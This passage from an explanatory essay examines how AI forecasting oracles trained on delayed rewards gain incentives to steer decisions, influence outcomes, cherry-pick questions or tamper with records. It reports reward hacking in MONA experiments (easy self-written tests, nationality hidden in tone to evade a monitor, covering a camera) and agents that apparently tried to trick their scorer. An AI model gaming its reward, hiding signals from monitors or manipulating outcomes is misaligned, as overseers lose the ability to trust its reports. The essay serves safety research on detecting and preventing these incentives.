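The oracle gains from this lie because the worse option is more predictable. If the appeal had a 45% chance of success, its expected penalty would be 0.2475, and honesty would score better. Other scores have the same weakness. According to Hudson, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single adviser leads a decision maker to the right option, if the decision maker always takes the one that looks best. In their example, which uses the logarithmic score, one option has a 50%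 chance of success and the other 25%. By reporting 20% for the better option, the adviser steers the decision maker to the worse one and lowers its own expected penalty from 0.69 to 0.56.

Even an oracle that never tries to mislead would learn unevenly from such decisions. If it wrongly gives A a 90% chance, the council tries A, and the oracle corrects its forecast as results come in. But if it wrongly gives A a 3% chance, the council never tries A, so the error can last indefinitely.

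### Decision markets

Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Traders bet on the result of each option in a separate prediction market, the decision maker takes the option with the best price, and bets on the other options are void.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this fails when each trader earns the improvement over the previous forecast. A company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market gives solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%, but the last trader believes solar's chance is only 33%. If the trader corrects that forecast, the company chooses wind, the bets on solar are void, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The trader then expects to improve on the market's Brier score by 0.11, even though the company makes what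 the trader considers the worse investment.

A lone oracle gains by steering the council towards a predictable option, while a trader gains by steering the company towards an option the market has misjudged.

### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposed a fix that also works for a single oracle. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being picked, then divides the oracle's score by the chance the chosen option had of being picked.

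Let rₐ be the probability that the council chooses option a after seeing the forecasts, pₐ the option's real chance of success, and qₐ the oracle's forecast. If the council chooses a, the penalty is (qₐ − y)²/rₐ. The council does so with probability rₐ, so the expected penalty over all options is

Σ rₐ · [pₐ(1 − pₐ) + (qₐ − pₐ)²] / rₐ = Σ [pₐ(1 − pₐ) + (qₐ − pₐ)²]

The forecasts still influence the council's choice, but the probabilities of that choice cancel out of the oracle's expected penalty. The oracle therefore gains nothing by steering the choice, and its expected penalty is lowest when every forecast is honest. In the table, the random draw picks the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time.

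| Scheme | Expected penalty for honesty (60% and 5%) | Expected penalty for the lie (0% and 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Random draw, no division | 0.23 | 0.075 |
| Random draw, with division | 0.29 | 0.65 |

The middle row shows that an occasional random choice is not enough without the division. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to those marked less often.

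They also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. If the council would never try an option, two oracles with different beliefs about it would have the same best report, which can't be honest for both. But the council doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters only need to trust that no option is ruled out.

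Random choice also solves a problem with honest forecasts. Suppose the council will survey the wall's foundations and raise the wall only if they are weak. With weak foundations, the risk of a flood is 60% for the present wall and 20% for a higher one. With sound foundations, it is 10% for the present wall. The honest forecasts are then 20% if the council raises the wall and 10% if it doesn't, so raising the wall seems to double the risk, even though it cuts the risk by two thirds when the foundations are weak. If the council decided at random, the two forecasts would compare walls that were equally likely to have weak foundations. The council could also ask for a separate pair of forecasts for each possible survey result.

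### What the random choices cost

An option that the council tries 5% of the time has a weight of 20, which makes the score very noisy. About once in 400 decisions, the council will try the appeal to farmers and it will succeed. An honest oracle then receives a penalty of 0.95² × 20, or about 18, which is more than sixty times its average penalty. In a training run of a few hundred decisions, one or two such penalties could outweigh all the other scores.

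Learning about the rarely chosen option is also slow. By the formula used earlier for outcomes, it takes about 76 independent trials of B to tell a forecast of 5% from one of 15%, or about 1,500 decisions if B is tried once in twenty. The 76 councils that made the appeal instead of offering payments would have about 42 more failures in total. Choosing B less often would reduce the failures per decision but increase the weight and the number of decisions needed.

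This may be acceptable for low-stakes choices that come up repeatedly. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies decision markets to learning agents in simulated problems of this type, where an agent sees only the result of the option taken. The council, however, will build only one wall. In theory the incentive for honesty holds even for a single decision, because it depends only on the expected score. But training would have only one heavily weighted result to learn from, and no council would accept a 5% chance of deliberately building the wrong wall.

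The oracle also has to believe that the council would take a bad option if the draw picked it. Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to do so may not be credible, and Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Hudson shows that with two competing oracles, the council can limit the draw to options it is willing to risk and still reward honesty about every option in the draw.

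### Paying the oracle for good results

The council could instead ask for a recommendation, follow it, and reward the oracle according to how well things turn out. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which rewards of this kind make an adviser recommend the best option and forecast its value honestly.

A simple example gives the oracle one point if the chosen option succeeds and subtracts its Brier penalty. An honest forecast for an option with a chance p of success then has an expected reward of

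p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward is 0.36 for recommending the payments and 0.0025 for recommending the appeal, so the oracle does better by recommending the payments. Reporting the chance as q when it is really p lowers the expected reward by (p − q)², as usual. Chandak and colleagues' first reward for open-ended questions has the same form, but it depends on whether the answer is right instead of whether the project succeeds.

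Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rewards as shares in the project. Each share pays a point if the project succeeds, and each further share costs more than the last. The oracle buys shares until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, so the final price reveals its forecast.

They prove that a single adviser can't be given a strict incentive to reveal anything beyond the best option and its expected value. For the wall, such an incentive could get the adviser to reveal the project's expected value to the city, but not the separate chance of a sudden collapse. Rewarding accuracy about the details would bring back the original problem. If the best option had ten equally likely results and another option was certain to end badly, an honest adviser would score 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second under the quadratic score they use, so it would recommend the certain failure.

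A developer who wants details about the recommendation's consequences could ask a separate oracle to forecast them, giving it no say in the recommendation. This would fail if the two oracles were copies that maximised their joint reward, because the adviser could then recommend something predictable to help the forecaster.

Rewarding the oracle for results also changes its incentives. Under an ordinary proper score, it gains nothing from success itself. Once it holds shares in the result, it gains from whatever the developer records as success, however that comes about. If success means that enough farmers sign a contract by December, the oracle might recommend contracts so lenient that farmers can sign them and still keep their fields dry. A share in the result is a familiar way to align interests with a human consultant, but giving one to an oracle sacrifices part of the reason for building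 a system that only answers questions.

Hudson objects that this method requires the decision maker to specify what it values, which is often difficult, and that the outcome might change those values or people's ability to report honestly. One possible reply is that the council needn't write down all its values in advance, because it only has to judge the one result that occurs. That is easier, but the council still couldn't judge a flood wall until the city had seen how well it worked.

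Some advisers have a stake in the decision apart from any payment for their advice. An engineer who owns a riverside house might understate the flood risk because a wall would spoil the view. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier proposes paying such experts enough to make up for decisions they dislike. He assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event they forecast, but a wall does affect flooding. To use this method on an oracle, the developer would also need to know what the oracle prefers, which is hard to find out.

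### What is left for a single large decision

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, competition between forecasters and several other fixes as interchangeable ways to get an outcome label that the advice can't distort. For a decision the council will make only once, the most practical way to get such a label may be to test part of the question on a small scale.

Before it approaches every farmer along the river, the council could offer payments in some villages and make the appeal in others. Both forecasts would then resolve, so the oracle could not avoid a test by steering the council, and the scores would not need large weights. About 24 independent villages would be enough to tell an honest forecast of 60% from a false one of 20%. A wall is harder to test this way, because building a short stretch at each height would show how much the ground sinks but not whether people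 build more houses behind a higher wall.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable proxies for the consequences of each option. Their scores then don't depend on which option is chosen, so the decision maker can always take the best one. For example, the oracle could forecast how each height of wall will perform in a scale model of the river, and engineers could test both heights. As with other indicators, this is useful only to the extent that results in the model predict what would happen in the real river.

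The same experiment may also have happened unintentionally in other cities. If a national flood fund has too many applicants and chooses among them by lottery, some cities get a higher wall and otherwise similar cities don't. The developer can score forecasts for both groups and, if the odds differed between cities, divide the scores by those odds as before. An oracle asked about a past lottery can't have influenced the draw, but the results must not be in its training text. Without a lottery, the comparison has the same confounding problem as the surrogate index.

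A panel can give a verdict on both options, even the one nobody tried. But if the panel meets after the city has built the wall, the decision affects what evidence the panel sees, and the oracle could gain by recommending the option on which the verdict is easier to predict. To prevent this, the panel could study a random sample of questions and seal its verdicts before the council reads the advice. The oracle would still be learning to predict the panel's opinion, so this method has all the limits of using human judgement as a label.

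An entry in an online contest for uses of oracles suggested having a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, draft a nuclear arms treaty. The reward could be the number of countries that sign or, if the aim was to reduce risk, the change in the median forecast on a Metaculus question about nuclear accidents. But a treaty that nobody has read can't gain signatures or change the forecast, so the oracle's reward wouldn't depend on what it wrote.

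If the developer let the forecasters read the draft, the reward would depend on the draft, but the oracle would then earn the most by reassuring them. Their median forecast would also move with unrelated news. The developer could make a fairer comparison by asking them for the chance of an accident with the treaty in force and the chance without it, but only one of those forecasts could ever resolve.

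## How late rewards give the oracle a stake in what happens

An oracle that earns a share of a project's success has an obvious stake in the result, but one rewarded only for accuracy can acquire a stake too, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others and the oracle may be able to influence which one occurs. We have already seen that a published forecast can change its own outcome, and a late reward gives the oracle many more opportunities to influence it. Between a forecast in 2027 and its resolution at the end of 2045, the council will ask the oracle about budgets, building permits and repairs, and each answer could make a flood more or less likely.

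### The argument and its premises

The argument from delay to influence has three premises and a conclusion:

- The oracle's reward depends on an event that happens after it answers.
- The oracle's other answers or actions can affect that event.
- Training reinforces whatever raised the reward, whether that was better forecasting or influence over the event.
- Training can therefore favour influence.

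How many of the premises hold depends on how the developer trains and uses the oracle.

If the developer trains the oracle on questions about events that are already over, nothing the oracle writes can change those events, so the argument fails. The one exception is when the developer looks up each outcome on a live web page after the oracle has answered, because a system that could edit the page could change the recorded result.

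When a question is still open and the oracle's answer is published, the oracle can affect the event, but training may not credit it for doing so. Suppose the oracle's advice on maintenance in 2030 prevents a flood and so improves the score of its 2027 forecast. If training adjusts the oracle for each answer using only that answer's own score, the advice gets no credit for improving the forecast's score. It does get credit if one episode covers both answers, or if the developer compares versions of the oracle by their track records and keeps the best.

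Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this problem for a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. They insist that each reward cover only one answer, because a series of answers could be dangerous even if each is harmless. They also advise against running a second oracle before the first one's reward is settled, since the two could collude. If an oracle answered one question a week and each took nineteen years to resolve, about 990 rewards would be unsettled at any time.

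**An oracle with tools.** A system that can send messages or change files is not strictly an oracle, but many forecasting systems already search the web and run code. Training by reward makes everything the model did in a run more or less likely in future, including its use of tools. Han and colleagues' models searched the web before forecasting the next day's temperature in Dallas, but the searches could not affect the weather. If a model could also post messages, and one of them helped bring about the event the model forecast, training would reinforce the message along with the forecast. All three premises would then hold within a single run.

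### How large the stake is

An honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance. If the oracle can raise the chance to 90% and forecasts 90%, its expected penalty falls to 0.09. This reduction of 0.16 is nearly eight times the improvement Turtel and colleagues' model got from training on 7,076 questions, although the oracle would get it only on questions it could influence this strongly.

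Weak influence is worth much less. Suppose an attempt to raise the event's probability from 50% to 90% succeeds with probability s, and the oracle doesn't know in advance whether it will. Its best forecast is 0.5 + 0.4s, and the saving is 0.16s². With a one-in-ten chance of success, the saving is only 0.0016. Small influences matter more when the event is already fairly predictable. For example, lowering a flood risk from 17% to 16% saves about 0.007.

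The stake changes once the oracle has committed itself to a forecast q. Its expected penalty is then

q² + p(1 − 2q)

An oracle that has forecast a 17% chance of a flood lowers this penalty by 0.0066 for every percentage point it takes off the risk, so both it and the city benefit from reducing the risk. But if it has forecast 90%, it lowers its penalty by 0.008 for every point it adds to the risk, so it does better if the flood comes. It has no stake in whether the city floods only if its forecast is exactly 50%.

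### An incentive is not yet a motive

These calculations show only that a reward would favour influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would adopt that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

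None of this requires a motive, meaning an aim that the trained system would carry into new situations. An oracle might learn that a certain style of maintenance advice goes with high scores without treating the flood as something to cause or prevent. A system could also have a motive that the current reward never encouraged. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) concede in *MONA* that a model may have acquired a "character" from other training that leads it to exploit its reward anyway. A developer can remove an incentive by changing the reward, but a motive the system has already learned might survive the change.

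Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't prevent it either. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident. They often prefer such a system to one with an incentive to keep people's preferences fixed, because the second would have a reason to stop them from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

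### Choosing which questions to answer

An oracle can also improve its average score by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove this for human forecasters who want the lowest possible average Brier score. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p). If that is higher than the forecaster's average so far, answering makes the average worse in expectation.

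For a forecaster with an average of 0.20, the limits are the two solutions of p(1 − p) = 0.20, which are about 0.28 and 0.72. In expectation, the forecaster gains by skipping every question whose probability falls between these limits, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecast between about 45% and 55% would make the average worse whatever happened, because even the more favourable outcome would give a score above 0.20.

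As the forecaster skips questions, more of the remaining ones become worth skipping. Suppose the probabilities of the available questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A perfectly informed forecaster who answers all of them averages 0.167, and would then gain by skipping everything between 21% and 79%. The average on the remaining questions is 0.091, which makes it worth skipping everything between 10% and 90%. If this continued, the forecaster would answer only questions whose outcomes were practically certain.

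An oracle with an average of 0.20 would therefore tell the council about a wall with a 17% risk of overtopping, where its expected penalty is 0.14. It would avoid a wall with a 40% risk, where the penalty is 0.24, even though the council needs advice most on that wall.

Letting the oracle choose which questions to answer also draws it towards questions it can affect. It would normally skip a question about an event with a 50% chance of happening. But if its other answers can raise that chance to 90%, the question becomes one of the better ones to answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions of this type the worst to put to an oracle whose answers people read, because the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

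An oracle can be selective even without a list to choose from. It can decline to answer, as Chandak and colleagues' model did on about 40% of questions when answering "Unknown" carried no penalty. It can also choose how to interpret a loosely worded question. If the council asks whether "the river will flood", the oracle could answer about water coming over the wall or about water entering homes, whichever it can predict better. A system that writes its own short-term indicators has even more freedom. The council may also stop asking difficult questions if the oracle answers them vaguely.

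### Learners that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues tested when a learning system develops an incentive to influence its own data. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. In another test, the learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should never cooperate.

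Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this training, large groups often learned to sacrifice present reward for future reward, although the reward had not changed.

This happened partly because the selection compared learners over several rounds, but the problem also appeared when the researchers applied selection after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current reward tends to be high. This correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard method, ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards.

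A developer could easily create the same conditions for an oracle. Suppose a company gives each city one of several versions of its oracle, compares the versions' accuracy every year, and builds the next version from the most accurate one. Even if each version learned only from rewards for single answers, the yearly comparison favours any version whose advice made its cities more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender predicted what users would click. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed more and the audience narrowed faster towards a single type of user. The simulation assumed that recommendations affect users, so it can't show how large such effects are on real sites. But it suggests that tests on weak systems may understate the risk, because these extra changes appeared only with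 recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

One remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner inherits the effects of its actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, though some small groups still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well for the recommender. A developer could similarly rotate oracles between cities, but the method assumes that the environments don't affect each other, which is false for cities on the same river.

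### Tampering with the record

The developer scores a forecast against the recorded outcome, so an oracle with a stake in an event has the same stake in what the record shows. The record may be much easier to change than the event. Two recent cases show how people can be tempted to change a record when money depends on a single source.

Polymarket settled bets on the daily temperature in Paris using a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. On 15 April 2026, the reading jumped to nearly 22°C after staying around 18°C for most of the day, according to NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike*. A similar jump occurred on 6 April, and no nearby station recorded either one. Betting on each day's temperature was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).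 The national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police.

*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim, NPR, 2026) describes the case as a suspected betting scam. People on online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a hairdryer, but the authorities were still investigating when NPR published the story. Han and colleagues train models on the same kind of temperature question.

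The other case involved a map of the war in Ukraine that Polymarket used to settle bets. In November 2025, someone edited the map to show a false Russian advance in the city of Myrnohrad. A bet on the city's capture paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. NV's *Unauthorized edit to Ukraine frontline map triggers massive betting payout* (2025) reports that the map's publisher, the Institute for the Study of War, confirmed an unauthorised edit. The suspicion that a bettor was responsible rests on the timing.

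The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* says that the map now carries one notice while staff are editing it and another when the day's changes are final. A developer could similarly wait for final records and compare several sources. A second weather station would have exposed the jumps in Paris. But the wall may have only one gauge in 2045, and the council may have asked the oracle where to put it.

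AI agents have also taken an interest in how they are scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents had apparently wanted to understand their evaluation's scorer. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that they made long, coordinated efforts to trick the scorer. These agents had tools and were working on hacking tasks, so the incident is weak evidence about systems that only answer questions.

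### Fixed questions and baselines

The simplest way to stop an oracle from selecting its questions is to choose them in advance and score it on all of them, treating a refusal as a forecast of the base rate. The oracle then can't improve its record by avoiding difficult questions. But it has to work on questions where it has little to contribute, and the set won't include problems nobody has thought of yet. The oracle also keeps any stake it has in how the questions in the set resolve.

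Another option is to score the oracle relative to a baseline b, such as the crowd's forecast. Subtracting the baseline's expected penalty gives

(q − p)² − (b − p)²

The unavoidable part p(1 − p) has cancelled, so a question no longer counts against the oracle just because the event is uncertain. But Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants the best average can still gain by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen. A forecast of 0% beats the crowd by only 0.0025, while good forecasters on these platforms tend to beat it by 0.05 or more, so a perfect answer would lower their average advantage. Adding up the advantages instead of averaging them solves this problem.

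A total can also create an incentive to copy the crowd. Some platforms compare a forecaster's penalty with the average of other people's penalties, instead of with the penalty for those people's average forecast. If two people say 10% and 50%, someone who copies their average of 30% gains 0.04 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the question.

A baseline can also make the oracle's stake in the event more dangerous. An oracle that forecasts the true chance p expects to beat a baseline forecast of b by (p − b)², so it gains most from events that the crowd didn't expect. Suppose the crowd gives the flood a 17% chance. An oracle that could secretly prevent the flood would gain 0.03, and one that could secretly cause it would gain 0.69. Under the ordinary Brier score, either would lower its expected penalty by 0.14. The extra incentive to cause surprises disappears only if the baseline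 forecaster can foresee the oracle's influence as well as the oracle can, which is roughly what Hudson's competing oracles are meant to achieve.

The oracle could also gain by making the baseline less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen note that a person could open extra accounts and fill them with bad forecasts. They also describe a dubious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of US Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the prediction market PredictIt, a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then ended the day at 70. A political scientist who investigated the poll thought its creators mainly wanted attention, but they could have bet on the change in price.

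### Replacing outcomes with approval

A more thorough remedy is to complete the reward before the oracle's influence can pay off. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a version called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). After each step, the model receives

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Training increases this sum for the present step and ignores the rewards of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the model then has an incentive to control its present situation, immediate reward and approval, but no later situations or rewards. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the model can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

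They tested the method in three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that is now old, on tasks with two steps:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so it scored well on its own tests and badly on hidden ones. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones.
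- **Loan decisions.** The model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide using only the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality noticed almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions were about as good as possible without knowing nationality.
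- **A camera and two blocks.** In a simple grid world, a program earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw this happen. A program that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended.

The camera test most resembles an oracle that tampers with the river gauge. The tests were deliberately simple, but Farquhar and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which language models tampered with their rewards or manipulated the users who rated them.

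For the council, approval could mean that engineers judge the forecast today and nobody ever scores it against the river. The oracle would have no reward at stake in 2046, but it would again be learning to satisfy a grader. Approval could come from something more careful than a quick rating, such as a long research project or a prediction market, as long as it doesn't use the actual results of the model's actions. Markets have a particular weakness, because traders in the loan example who spotted the hidden signal could correctly predict a high reward, and the developer would then mistake their confidence for approval.

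Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and they accept that it will prevent a model from learning some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. This drawback would be especially serious for forecasting, because a forecast is most valuable when it is right and the experts are wrong.

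A developer can compromise by counting rewards for a limited number of steps and using approval for the rest. In the grid world, counting rewards over more steps usually improved performance but made the program more likely to block the camera.

### Whether chains of short rewards remove the stake

Recursive forecasting, which scores each forecast against the oracle's next one, gives quick rewards and still uses the outcome at the end, but it doesn't entirely remove the oracle's stake in what happens. If all the forecasts are honest, the expected penalties along the chain add up to p(1 − p), the same as for a single forecast. For the flood question, 228 monthly steps would split an expected penalty of 0.14 into parts that average about 0.0006.

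These parts give the oracle a different kind of stake, because its penalty is lower when there is less news. Suppose it cares only about next month's reward and could raise the flood risk from 50% to 90%. If there is no other news, it gains nothing by doing so, because it can predict next month's forecast perfectly in either case. Now suppose an inspection of the wall has a 20% chance of raising the forecast from 17% to 57% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 7%. The expected penalty for this month's forecast is then 0.04. If the oracle persuades the council to postpone the inspection, the penalty falls to zero. The chain therefore gives it a stake in keeping the council ignorant, which a single forecast scored in 2046 would not.

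The last forecaster in the chain still has a direct stake in the river and the gauge. If it can tamper with the gauge, earlier forecasters have no particular reason to help, but they have a reason to predict the false reading. The last forecaster's influence on the gauge would therefore distort every earlier forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem when they let approval depend on results. They had a fixed model decide on the rewritten loan application and used its decision as the approval, in place of an overseer's judgment. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it learned to signal nationality to the fixed model through tone. Using a later forecast as the source of reward has the same weakness, because the oracle makes that forecast after seeing some effects of its earlier answers.

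If the developer uses the chain to reward advice, the oracle has a full stake in what happens. Suppose the reward for this month's maintenance advice is the fall in next month's forecast of recorded floods. Any advice that lowers the forecast then earns reward, including advice that makes the gauge less reliable. Temporal-difference methods normally teach a system to act in this way, by passing the value of distant rewards back to early actions.

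Arun warns that self-fulfilling forecasts could become much harder to handle if the AI acts in the world between forecasts, but that restricting it to forecasting could make it far less useful. Arun also thinks the AI would find it quite hard to shape the world by repeatedly answering the same question. That seems right for one question about a river, but less so for an oracle that also advises the city on its budget and building permits.

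### A test for influence

A developer can look for influence by comparing the oracle's errors on questions it can affect with its errors on similar questions it can't. Suppose many towns plan to repair their flood defences by December. The developer randomly picks half of them to get the oracle's advice on the repairs, and the rest get advice from engineers. The oracle learns which towns will get its advice and then forecasts whether each town will finish on time. Its forecasts stay sealed until December, so it can affect the outcome only through its advice.

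If the oracle's errors are clearly smaller in the towns it advises, its advice has probably made those towns more predictable. Without the random draw, the difference could mean that the oracle advises towns that are easier to predict. Strong influence would be easy to detect. If the chance of finishing is 50% in the other towns and the oracle's advice raises it to 90%, about nine independent towns in each group would be enough to meet the same two-standard-error threshold as before. If the advice raises the chance only to 60%, about 380 in each group would be needed.

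Good advice should help towns finish their repairs, so a difference doesn't prove that the influence is harmful. It also doesn't prove that the reward caused the difference. To test that, the developer could train a second oracle in the same way but leave out rewards for any question its advice could affect. If the difference is smaller for this oracle, the reward is probably responsible. Engineers who don't know which oracle wrote the advice could then judge whether it served the towns or only made them easier to predict, for example by recommending repairs so trivial that every town would finish them.

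The developer should also check the official records against a source the oracle doesn't know about, and count how often the oracle declines questions in each group. If it answers freely about towns it advises but avoids questions about the others, the measured difference between the groups may be too small.

Before the developer relies on an oracle for longer questions, a test that ends in December can reveal a habit of steering events, though it can't show what the oracle would do with nineteen years to influence an outcome. The developer should repeat the test with each new version, because influence that was absent in a weak oracle may appear in a more accurate one, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' recommender.
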